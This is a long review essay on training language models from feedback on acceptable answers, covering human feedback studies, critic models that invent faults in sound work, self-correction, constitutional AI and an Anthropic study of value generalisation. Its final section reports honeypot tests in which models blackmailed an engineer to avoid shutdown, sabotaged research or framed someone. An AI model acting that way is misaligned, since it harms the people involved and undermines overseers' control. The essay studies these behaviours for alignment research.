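These figures show that a consistent preference is hard to learn from answers that barely differ on it, and that adding more models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers. They don't measure how well a model would learn real people's values, because the same judge provided the training choices and scored the results.

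The same problem could arise with the sales record. If all four answers object to the December entry because it may be illegal, annotators will mostly explain their choices by wording, length or the suggested next step, unless someone asks them what is missing. A developer could instead request answers based on different considerations, such as the law, the people who rely on the accounts and the user's position at work. Someone would still have to check that each answer is acceptable, because a model asked for four different answers may make one worse in order to make it different.

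## What helps people learn from work that already succeeded?

Annotators explain what they liked about an answer, but a learner may gain little from hearing their reasons. Psychologists have studied what learners gain from comments on successful work, mostly using facts, school exercises and training drills. Their experiments can't show how a language model would respond to a comment, but they are the best evidence on when such comments help anyone.

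### Telling people they were right

Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005), in *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, taught 258 people twenty words of Luganda, a Ugandan language, over the internet. Everyone saw each word with its English translation twice, and most people then took two tests in one of four groups. After each response, one group moved straight on, another waited five seconds at a blank screen, a third learned whether they were right, and the fourth saw the correct translation. A final test followed a week later. Seeing the translation raised final recall by 494% compared with no feedback when someone's first response had been wrong or missing. The four groups did about equally well when the first response had been right, even on answers people had doubted.

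Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *Correcting a Metacognitive Error*, suspected that this design had missed the answers most likely to benefit. Pashler and colleagues let people tick a box instead of guessing, so people probably withheld many correct answers they doubted. In Butler and colleagues' study, thirty students had to answer all 40 general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, and rate their confidence every time. For half the questions, the computer then showed the question again with the correct answer for four seconds. After a five-minute computer game, the students typed their answers to the same questions without seeing any options.

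| First answer | Correct on the final test, with feedback | Correct on the final test, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 82% | 3% |
| Right | 93% | 79% |
| Right, but rated a guess | 85% | 40% |

Feedback therefore doubled retention of correct guesses. It made no significant difference to correct answers that students had given with high confidence, most of which they remembered anyway. A second experiment with a two-day delay found a similar overall benefit for right answers (93% with feedback, 78% without). Feedback also made the students better judges of what they knew. On questions with feedback, their average confidence in the final test was 83% and they got 82% right. On questions without it, their average confidence was 56% and they got 47% right.

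Many of the correct guesses were probably luck. In the first experiment, students rated 367 answers as guesses, and 118 of them (32%) were right, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random. So for most of the questions they guessed correctly, the feedback probably taught students a fact they didn't know. This helps reconcile the two studies, because people who can recall a word without help gain little from hearing it again, while people who pick the right option by luck still have something to learn.

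Feedback also takes time. Sixty-eight students in California learned two lists of sixteen Swahili words, with about sixteen minutes for each list. On one list, they saw the correct translation after every attempt. On the other, either they could choose to skip it or a computer skipped it whenever they were right, and the time saved went to extra tests. Skipping raised the number of tests per word from four to almost six, and recall a day or two later from 63% to 72%. Whether the student or the computer decided when to skip made no reliable difference. So feedback on a right answer, even if harmless in itself, can reduce learning overall if it takes time from more useful practice.

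### Reviewing a success

Working out why something went right takes much longer than being told that it did, and people are less inclined to do it after a success than after a failure. *Dental trainees reflect more critically on negative experiences* compared written reflections by Japanese trainees who each described one memorable event from their year of training. In all seven years studied, more trainees chose a positive event, but those who chose a negative one reflected more deeply.

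Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether a structured review could change this. They studied two companies of an elite Israeli army unit during a navigation course, in which each soldier memorised a route, then had to find about five points along it without a map. After each exercise, every soldier spent about fifteen minutes reviewing it with a commander. One company discussed only what had gone wrong, which was the unit's usual practice. In the other, commanders also asked about the decisions behind the successful parts, and soldiers finished by naming three things to improve or keep. The table shows average scores, based mainly on the points found and the time taken, for three exercises in the week when the reviews differed.

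| Exercise | Failures reviewed | Failures and successes reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that reviewed both its successes and its failures improved by 30 points, and the other by 17. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The army didn't let Ellis and Davidi assign soldiers individually, so they compared two whole companies, which trained a week apart under different commanders. The company that improved more also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Even setting these problems aside, the test for a difference in improvement gives a p-value of about 0.055, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in eighteen tries.

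The interviews show more about what the reviews changed. Ellis and Davidi asked ten soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure, and counted the causes they named. At first, soldiers in both companies named about four causes for a success and seven for a failure. After one company had spent a week reviewing both successes and failures, its soldiers named 7.3 causes for a success. The figure for the other company stayed at 4.0, then rose to 7.1 after its commanders also began reviewing both. The added causes were more often about planning and preparation, and less often about the soldier's feelings or the conditions that day. But the interviews took place two hours after a review, so soldiers may partly have been repeating what they had just discussed. Ellis and Davidi couldn't test whether naming more causes led to better navigation.

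Reviewing a good outcome can reveal a weakness. *Open-access healthcare debriefing videos need to incorporate more Safety-II learnings* describes a debriefing in which a medical team had kept chest compressions at the right pace. The facilitator asked one participant whether the pace had been hard to keep up. It had, and the participant had begun to slow down before a colleague corrected the rhythm. Another team member then suggested trying a metronome. A checklist would have recorded only that the compressions were correct, although the result had depended on a colleague who might not be there next time.

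Which part of a success people review also matters. *Systematic Reflection* (Ellis, Carette and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that Ellis, Mendel and Nir published in 2006. After succeeding or failing at a task, people reviewed their correct actions, their errors or both. Those who had succeeded improved most when they reviewed only their errors, while those who had failed improved most when they reviewed both.

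This seems to conflict with the army study, where adding successes to the review appeared to help. But the soldiers' usual reviews left out the successful parts of an exercise, including any mistakes made in them. If a soldier made a planning error but reached a point by a lucky turn, a review of failures would never cover that error. Both results are consistent with the idea that a success is worth reviewing for what nearly went wrong. Ellis and colleagues suggest instead that people feel safe enough to discuss their errors after a success, while after a failure they need to hear about their correct actions to restore their confidence.

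### Praise, verdicts and information

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 131 studies and found that feedback helped on average, although about a third of the effects were negative. They measured effects as a standardised difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{1} - \bar{x}_{2}}{s}$$

The average effect of feedback was 0.38, calculated as the average score with feedback minus the average without it, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention away from the task and towards the self.

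Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, list how the effect varied with the kind of feedback and task:

| Comparison | Effect sizes |
|---|---|
| Feedback with praise / without praise | 0.09 / 0.34 |
| Told the answer was correct / incorrect | 0.43 / 0.25 |
| Feedback on changes since earlier attempts / no such feedback | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Very complex task / task that isn't complex | 0.03 / 0.55 |

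Praise and confirmation had quite different results, although a reviewer might use either to say that an answer passes. The last row is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve something as complicated as ethical advice. But these comparisons are all between different studies, so other differences in tasks or learners may explain part of the gaps.

People learn more from hearing "correct" than "incorrect", which is compatible with the results of Pashler and colleagues, who compared feedback on a right answer with no feedback on it. The difference may have little to do with how much information the feedback contains. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) describes a task in which people guess which of two symbols stands for an animal. Either verdict reveals the answer, because there are only two symbols, yet people remember less after learning that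 they were wrong. Fishbach's explanation is that failure is unpleasant, so people stop paying attention, and that learning from it takes an extra step, because they have to replace their first guess with the alternative.

Hattie and Timperley also sort feedback by what it is about: the task ("You need to include more about the Treaty of Versailles"), the process behind the work, the learner's ability to check their own work, or the learner as a person. They consider comments on the person, such as "That's an intelligent response, well done", the least effective. Comments on the task help, but often only with that task. In one study they cite, students improved on the questions that had received feedback but didn't apply what they had learned to other questions. Hattie and Timperley argue that comments on process are better for deeper learning.

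A reviewer could therefore write the comment about the January sale and the missing contract date in two ways. "It never asked whether the contract was signed in December" is about the task. "Before advising, work out which missing fact could change the advice, and ask for it" is about the process, and would also apply to a question about a lease or a dismissal. If Hattie and Timperley are right, a person would learn more from the second version, provided they could see how it applied to the answer they had just written.

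*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined the results of 435 educational studies covering about 61,000 people. The average effect of feedback was 0.48 standard deviations after excluding extreme results, and 17% of all effects were negative. Rewards and punishments had an effect of 0.24, corrective feedback 0.46, and feedback that also helped learners monitor their own work 0.99. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student given each type of feedback would score higher than about 59%, 68% and 84% of students without feedback, respectively.

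The largest figure calls for caution because it comes from 42 of the 994 effects, and the three kinds of feedback mostly weren't compared within the same studies. Effects were also larger in journal articles (0.49) than in dissertations (0.36), which suggests that weak results were less likely to be published in journals. The order of the three is easier to believe than their exact sizes, since Hattie and Timperley had also found that praise and rewards did little and that information about how to do better did more.

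### Explaining why an answer is right

A learner can also supply the explanation. In *Promoting Transfer*, Rittle-Johnson (2006) worked with 85 children aged 8 to 11 on problems such as 4 + 9 + 6 = 4 + __. Many children that age add all the numbers, or only those before the equals sign. Half of the groups were taught a correct method, and the other half had to invent one. One group in each half also had to explain answers. After solving a problem and learning the correct result, the children in these groups saw two answers from pupils at another school, one right and one wrong. They explained how each pupil had reached the answer and why it was right or wrong.

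Rittle-Johnson tested the children straight afterwards and again two weeks later. Some test problems had the same form as the practice problems. Others had the blank on the left, included subtraction or had no number that appeared on both sides, so children had to adapt the method. Explaining improved performance on both kinds, whether or not the children had received instruction. It didn't produce greater gains on a separate test of what an equals sign means. Explaining can therefore help children use a method more widely without measurably improving their grasp of the principle behind it.

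Every child in the explaining groups saw a wrong answer next to the right one, so the benefit may have come partly from the contrast. Siegler's 2002 experiments with the same kind of problem support this. Children who explained both why right answers were right and why wrong ones were wrong learned more than children who explained only the right ones. But Rittle-Johnson lists several earlier studies, in mathematics and science, in which prompting learners to explain made no difference.

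Asking people to explain what they are learning can even harm their learning. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had people learn to sort examples into categories, and asked some of them to explain why each example belonged where it did. Explaining led people to look for a broad pattern. When the pattern had exceptions, those who explained learned the categories less well, because they applied the pattern to examples that didn't fit it. The same tendency probably accounts for much of the benefit of explaining in other studies, since looking for a general rule works well when a reliable one exists.

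### What could carry over to models

Much of the human research is about motivation, and that part has no obvious counterpart in training. The usual updates depend on scores and token probabilities, and contain no term for pride or embarrassment. So there is no reason to expect a model to learn more from its errors after a success because it feels safe, or to need praise before criticism. Fishbach's result shouldn't carry over either. If a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, making the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely by the same amount. (This changes when there are many possible answers, because penalising one of them leaves open which of the others should replace it.)

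The tone of a comment could still matter for another reason. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with the comment in its prompt. A harsh comment may change the teacher's predictions more than a mild comment with the same content, because people write differently after harsh criticism and models learn from people's writing. The model is trained to imitate the teacher, so a harsh comment could make the training worse if it led the teacher to abandon sound advice.

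Students' confidence has a closer counterpart in how often a model already succeeds. With pass-or-fail scores, the GRPO advantage of each passing answer falls from 1.73 if two of eight answers pass to 0 if all eight do. A bare verdict of "correct" therefore has the most effect when the model rarely succeeds and none when it always does, much as feedback helped the students' guesses but not their confident answers. The resemblance is only partial, because Butler and colleagues measured what students remembered after minutes or days, while a model's weights don't fade with time, although later training can overwrite what they encode.

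A model can also be consistent about one part of an answer and not another. Suppose all eight answers about the January sale advise against the December entry, but five say it may be illegal, two say it would mislead people who rely on the accounts, and one says December is a busy month. By analogy with the students, a comment on the reason should teach the model more here than if all eight answers had mentioned the people who would be misled. That prediction needs testing on a model before anyone relies on it, because variation between samples isn't the same as a person's doubt. The comment would also help only if the reviewer's preferred reason was better.

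Examining why an answer succeeded may help models too, though in their case successes are neglected because of the training method. SDPO skips the feedback on passing answers, and Critique-GRPO prompts for revisions only if every answer in a group has failed. Like the soldiers' usual reviews, both leave lucky successes unexamined. The human evidence suggests asking what the success depended on and what nearly went wrong. For the January sale, a reviewer might ask whether the advice would be the same if the entry were legal.

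Just asking the model why it gave the advice is less promising, because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. People misjudge the causes of their successes too, but a commander who knows the route can challenge a soldier's account. Someone reviewing a model's answer needs a similar check, such as changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the answer changes.

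The results on transfer suggest a second caution, that a model could learn to ask good questions in many new situations and still give no more weight than before to the people its advice affects. Comments on the contract date might lead it to ask for missing facts about leases and dismissals as well, which would show that it had learned something more general than a sentence about contracts. But the children in Rittle-Johnson's study also used their method more widely without showing a better understanding of the equals sign. We need evidence from models to know whether training on reasons can change how much weight they give to the people affected.

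Overgeneralisation may be the most practical worry, since a reviewer who explains a good answer will usually state a broad principle. "Moving a sale to another month misleads people who rely on the accounts" is a sound reason in the original case. But suppose a different user says that a December sale was entered in the January accounts by mistake, and asks how to move it back. Moving it would make the accounts more accurate, but a model that had learned the broad pattern might object anyway, just as the people in Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder's experiments applied their patterns to the exceptions. Adding a case where the principle doesn't apply to the comment might prevent this. A developer could check by training one model on comments with the exception and another on comments without it, then testing both on requests like this one.

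## What happens when a model criticises answers that have nothing wrong with them?

In most of the training methods described so far, a model writes the critiques. A person who finds nothing to criticise can leave the answer alone, but a model asked for a critique will usually produce one. Its instructions strongly affect how much fault it finds. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument ten times. It never asserted a flaw, and it praised the writer for rejecting a false choice. When its memory contained notes from a student's earlier request for strict grading, it asserted a flaw all ten times and called the step it had praised a straw man.

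An answer key makes the damage measurable. *MatSciBench* (2025) had five models answer about a thousand materials science questions, review their own answers and revise them. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. The models had started with about two-thirds right, so they lost roughly 10% of their right answers and repaired 14% of their wrong ones. In 70% of the losses, the model had criticised a correct answer for a problem it didn't have. Needless changes to rounding or precision caused another 9%. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where the first answer was most likely to be right. (These were models such as GPT-4.1, which don't reason at length before answering.)

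How often models criticise sound work varies a lot. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), which tested only 15 correct database queries, one version of DeepSeek-R1 called 47% of them defective and o3-mini called none defective. *ACT as Human* (2025) had models check data labels, and they wrongly flagged 5–15% of the data. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve AI reviewers on recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false positives. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) found that the rate also depended on the criterion in a test on requirements documents, with false alarms most common for conformance and absent for correctness.

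### Rare flaws make most objections wrong

A critic that objects to 10% of sound answers is useful when many answers are bad. Let π be the share of answers with a real flaw, t the share of those flaws the critic catches, and f the share of sound answers it objects to. The share of its objections that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 2% of answers have a flaw, and the critic catches 90% of flaws but also objects to 10% of sound answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it objects to 18 of the 20 flawed ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 18 of its 116 objections (16%) are right. The table shows how this changes with the share of flawed answers, for a critic that catches 90% of flaws.

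| Answers with a real flaw | Objections that are right, if f is 10% | Objections that are right, if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

The same critic therefore gets less reliable as the model it criticises gets better.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. MagicSchool's automatic evaluators each look for one kind of failure. Over six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of those failures. When the team checked flags on 2,482 made-up test cases, only 24 of 4,002 were right (0.6%). The evaluator for shallow reasoning had flagged 55% of the cases. Another looked for excessive praise by counting encouraging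 phrases, so it flagged replies that gave a student specific and deserved praise.

But an answer labelled sound may still have a flaw. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by judges that were checking answers against source documents. None was clearly a false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had found a real error other than the one the researchers were testing for. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". So the true share of flawed answers may be well above 2%, especially if a weak reason counts as a flaw. The critic in the table would be right in 69% of its objections if that share were 20%. But a critic that looked for weak reasons would probably also raise more false objections, because reviewers agree less about weak reasons than about plain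 errors.

The critic's catch rate may also fall below 90%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction. If 2% of answers were flawed and the critic caught only 45% of those flaws, 8% of its objections would be right.

### From a false objection to a worse answer

A false objection does no harm if the model ignores it. To see what happens when models act on their doubts, let p be the share of answers that are right before revision, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and γ the share of right answers it spoils. The change in accuracy is

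$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,\gamma$$

Revision therefore helps only if

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement grows quickly as initial accuracy rises. If 75% of answers are right at first, revision must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If 95% are right, it must correct them at more than 19 times that rate. In that case, a revision step that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

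Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models that revised their answers with no new information. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. A fairly careful reviser can still lower accuracy when most of its answers are already right. Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89% of the BoolQ questions correctly. Its revisions corrected 35% of the wrong answers and made only 5.4% of the right ones wrong, but that amounted to 122 answers corrected and 159 made wrong.

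Some models improved a great deal, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K. That starting score is suspiciously low, since *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) measured the same model at 75% on a small set of GSM8K problems. Part of the gain may come from answers that a program couldn't read the first time. When *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated changes in content from repairs to an answer's format, most of the large apparent gains from self-correction disappeared.

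The best evidence for self-correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Self-correction raised the average score of five models on every benchmark tested. It helped most on logic formulas, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. It removed two-thirds of the errors there, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100% without making any right answer wrong. A model with a high starting score can still improve if it can check its work.

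The same procedure did more damage where checking was harder. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, although it corrected almost as many wrong answers. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, it replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Advice about the January sale is more like a Codenames clue than a logic formula, because several answers may be good and nothing in the prompt shows which is best.

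Older models showed the same pattern. Reitich reanalyses a well-known result in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 GSM8K problems and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. When it revised only the answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, the number rose to 195. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompted feedback from a model alone had succeeded on general tasks, but it found that self-correction worked well with reliable outside feedback.

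Outside material isn't always reliable. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included helper material written by another model. This is close to what happens when a reviewer adds an unnecessary comment to a good answer.

These figures probably understate the damage, because they leave out answers that keep the right verdict but lose a good reason for it.

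### How constitutional AI assumed a fault

The best-known use of self-criticism in training starts from the premise that the answer is bad. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The first stage of their method has five steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
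2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to critique its answer. One request begins "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful".
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm.
4. The program draws another principle and repeats the critique and revision, for four rounds in total.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on the revisions from all the rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

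(A second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a model choosing the less harmful of two answers.)

The request in step 2 assumes that the answer is harmful. This was a reasonable shortcut, because Bai and colleagues had chosen prompts for which the first answer usually was harmful. When most answers are flawed, even a careless critic's objections will mostly be right. The researchers also didn't ask for critiques of the ordinary helpful answers in the training mix.

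The researchers scored the revisions with a model trained on people's preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that high scores are less reliable. So by the third or fourth round, the model was often criticising an answer with little harm left in it. The fall in helpfulness doesn't prove that these late critiques were mistaken, since declining to help with a hack is bound to look less helpful. But if each extra caution also raised the harmlessness score, that score couldn't have revealed an unnecessary revision.

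Bai and colleagues then tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models produced more harmful revisions this way, but large models did about as well as they had with a critique. Many of the critiques the researchers read from their largest model were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. This is probably because the revision request already specified what to remove, so the critique didn't need to be accurate. An acceptable answer has no such harm to remove, so a revision that follows an inaccurate critique can only make an unnecessary change.

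Chacón Menke and Phan repeated the critique and revision steps on four models with about 8 or 9 billion weights, after suppressing their tendency to refuse. They used 90 harmful prompts and a single round, without fine-tuning on the results. The two models based on Llama produced revisions that were much less harmful than their original answers. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mainly because their critiques missed the harm, and some critiques even suggested improvements to a harmful answer. Suppressing refusals had also damaged Qwen2.5, whose score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 74% to 54%, close to guessing, so its poor critiques may be weak evidence about the unaltered model. Still, a critic may not find the right fault even when the request assumes there is one.

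### Longer critiques contain more invented faults

In the OpenAI study *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write summaries and to criticise them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. The models had to object even when a summary was perfect.

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Longer critiques missed fewer serious problems, but they also contained more invented bugs and more nitpicks, which are criticisms that are true but too minor to justify a change. To control the length, the researchers sampled many critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

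$$R + \lambda n$$

where R is a reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a bonus for each passage. A larger λ catches more bugs at the price of more false ones. The right setting depends on how many bugs there are to find, so a value chosen on buggy code would be too high for code that mostly works.

CriticGPT was trained mostly on buggy code. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then rate critiques of the result. Training on unmodified answers produced worse critics, partly because raters agreed less about which critique was better. Acceptable answers are therefore poor material for teaching a critic to find faults. But a critic trained on few sound answers may learn to report a fault every time, and tests that use only buggy code would not reveal this.

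Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, which helped to filter out false bugs. Their critiques were more thorough than those programmers wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

### Allowing "no change needed"

The simplest remedy is to let the critic say that nothing is wrong. When requesting a critique, Chacón Menke and Phan asked the model to identify whether the answer was harmful and to recommend a refusal "if necessary". They report that this wording, together with an explicit list of harms, stopped the models from flagging and altering harmless answers, but they give no figures. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to estimate separately whether an answer had any flaw, and suggest using that estimate to decide whether to ask for a critique.

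Zhang has better evidence that the wording of the instruction matters. Eleven models revised the same BoolQ answers under five instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. Instructions that pushed the model to switch its answer made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

Giving a critic the option to keep an answer can also make the critic useless. Zhang asked OLMo-3-7B to reply KEEP or CHANGE after reviewing each GSM8K answer, and treated an unclear reply as KEEP. The model kept all 1,301 answers that a program could read, including 768 wrong ones. It would have made no mistakes if tested only on correct answers, so anyone who adds a "no change needed" option should also test the critic on answers with known flaws.

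Rohlfs and colleagues tested for both false flags and missed failures when they revised MagicSchool's evaluators. Many evaluators now failed an answer only if several runs of the same judge, up to five, all failed it. The team also chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, and rewrote many of the rubrics so that judgement calls passed and one small lapse wasn't enough to fail an answer. On the same test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The revised evaluators also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check.

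If repeated runs of a critic made independent mistakes, requiring three runs to agree would reduce the share of sound answers it objects to from, say, 10% to 0.1%, while still catching 73% of flaws. With 2% of answers flawed, 94% of its objections would be right. Rohlfs and colleagues reached 49%, and repeated runs of one model will share many of its mistakes.

Their results also probably overstate how well the new evaluators perform, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same test cases. A more basic problem for acceptable answers is that the severe failures were designed to be unambiguous, while a useful comment on a good answer usually involves some judgement. An evaluator whose rubric passes every judgement call might well pass the answer about the January sale without mentioning the contract date.

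### Evidence for each fault

A critic can also be required to support its objections. The weakest form of support is a quotation. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) uses a critic prompt that requires a word-for-word quote of up to ten words for each error and allows the reply "NO ERRORS". When unsure, the critic should list up to five possible locations, on the grounds that coverage matters more than precision, but the same prompt then limits it to errors it is certain about. CriticGPT also attached its comments to quoted passages, and it still invented bugs. A quote proves that the words are in the answer, which helps when a critic misreads, but not that they are wrong. Quotes also don't suit omissions, such as the missing contract date.

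It is better for a model to check an answer before criticising it. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer called Skepthical that tests mathematical claims with algebra software, runs code to check numbers, and reads the cited papers. In astrophysics papers with deliberately inserted errors, it caught 47% of the false citations, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine learning papers, apparently because the other models' training already covered the literature. These results show that checking can find real faults, but not that it stops a reviewer from reporting false ones.

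Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, dealt with false objections directly. Their system criticises statistical models of data. For each suspected fault, a language model writes a short program that calculates a number from the data, such as how much a measurement varies between groups. The system runs the program on the real data and on many datasets simulated from the statistical model. With m simulated datasets, the p-value is

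$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[T(Y_i) \ge T(Y)\right]$$

where T(Y) is the number for the real data and T(Y_i) the number for simulated dataset i. This is the share of simulated datasets that look at least as extreme as the real one. The system keeps the objection only if that share is very small, after a correction for the number of faults it tested.

In one experiment, a model of radon levels in houses left out which floor the measurement came from. Five of the system's twenty critiques passed the test. Four named the missing variable, and the fifth found a real mismatch without identifying its cause. A critic that didn't test its objections recommended general additions, and the revised models often included every available variable, even ones unrelated to radon in this made-up dataset. When Li and colleagues created cases with no fault, the rate of false objections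 followed the threshold they had set.

A reviewer can check some objections to advice, such as the one about the contract date, even though advice has no p-value. "Open more warmly" would fail such a check even if users would prefer a warmer answer.

### Keeping the original unless the revision wins

The last safeguard is to have a judge compare the original and revised answers without knowing which is which. Saunders and colleagues found that a similar kind of selection can help. Their large models improved summaries more when they revised using the best of several sampled critiques than when they revised without a critique.

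The comparison has to be very accurate if most objections are false. Suppose that, of the 116 objections in the earlier example, the 18 right ones improve the answer and the 98 false ones make it worse. A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time will accept about 14 improvements and 20 damaged answers. If a revision must win two independent comparisons, the judge will accept about 12 improvements and 4 damaged answers. Two runs of the same judge won't be fully independent, so the real figures would fall between these. Many false objections will lead to harmless changes, which are neither improvements nor damage but can still shift the model's style if training uses them.

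Another difficulty is that a judge model may favour whichever answer comes first. In Reitich's experiments, a judge chose among four candidate answers and picked the original 79% of the time when it was listed first. When Reitich shuffled the order, the judge picked the first answer 67.5% of the time and the original only 28% of the time. Shuffling cut accuracy from 72% to 59% where the alternatives offered no improvement, but raised it from 46% to 64% where the original was wrong and one of the alternatives was right.

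The judge's tendency to pick the first answer had thus protected sound originals by accident. A blind comparison in random order removes that protection, which does more harm than good when nearly all the originals are sound. A developer can restore it by showing each pair in both orders and keeping the original unless the revision wins both times. A judge that always picks the first answer would then never replace an original.

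## Can revising acceptable answers teach values that hold in new situations?

A developer who accepts only the revisions that beat the original answers has better answers to train on, but the model may learn only how to answer those prompts. The closest test of whether it learns more is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained a model on several sets of answers in which the assistant behaved well, then measured its behavior in situations unlike most of the training prompts.

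### Ten thousand correct refusals

The work followed earlier tests in which Anthropic put models in fictional dilemmas and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A scenario that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave is called a honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the misconduct rate over three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the average was 22%.

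Researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant acted unethically. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the misconduct rate only to 15%, even though every example showed the right conduct.

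Next, they changed how the assistant wrote its answers by adding an instruction to the prompt during sampling, which they deleted before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, strongly oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans. The judge again removed the failures. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

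Two published samples show how these acceptable answers differ. In one, written without an added instruction, the assistant is inspecting damaged boats when staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival AI system. It weighs the suggestion against its goals and declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create new risks. In the other, written with the best instruction, the assistant could alter performance data in a comparison it considers unfair. It notes that this would falsify records, and plans to finish its urgent work, document the problem openly and object through the proper channels. Both answers pass, but in the second the assistant pays more attention to its obligations and also has a better plan, so the answers differ in more than their reasons.

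### Advice for someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues then built a dataset that looked much less like the tests. In "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and they ask the assistant for advice. The question about the January sale would fit in well. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
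2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, for example by cutting background that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Sample an answer, with a temporary instruction that encourages conduct in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

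The last step resembles the critique and revision in constitutional AI, but it doesn't assume that the first answer was harmful.

In a transcript the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks about automated defences against hackers. Staff must approve any action that could affect more than 10% of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response, so the architect asks what the new limit should be. Claude declines to choose a number, since the decision depends on details of the grid and should involve more people. It asks what caused the earlier failure, suggests letting the system act alone only when the action is easy to reverse, and asks whether approval itself could be faster. The concern for human oversight affects the substance of the advice, rather than appearing only as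 a sentence about ethics at the end.

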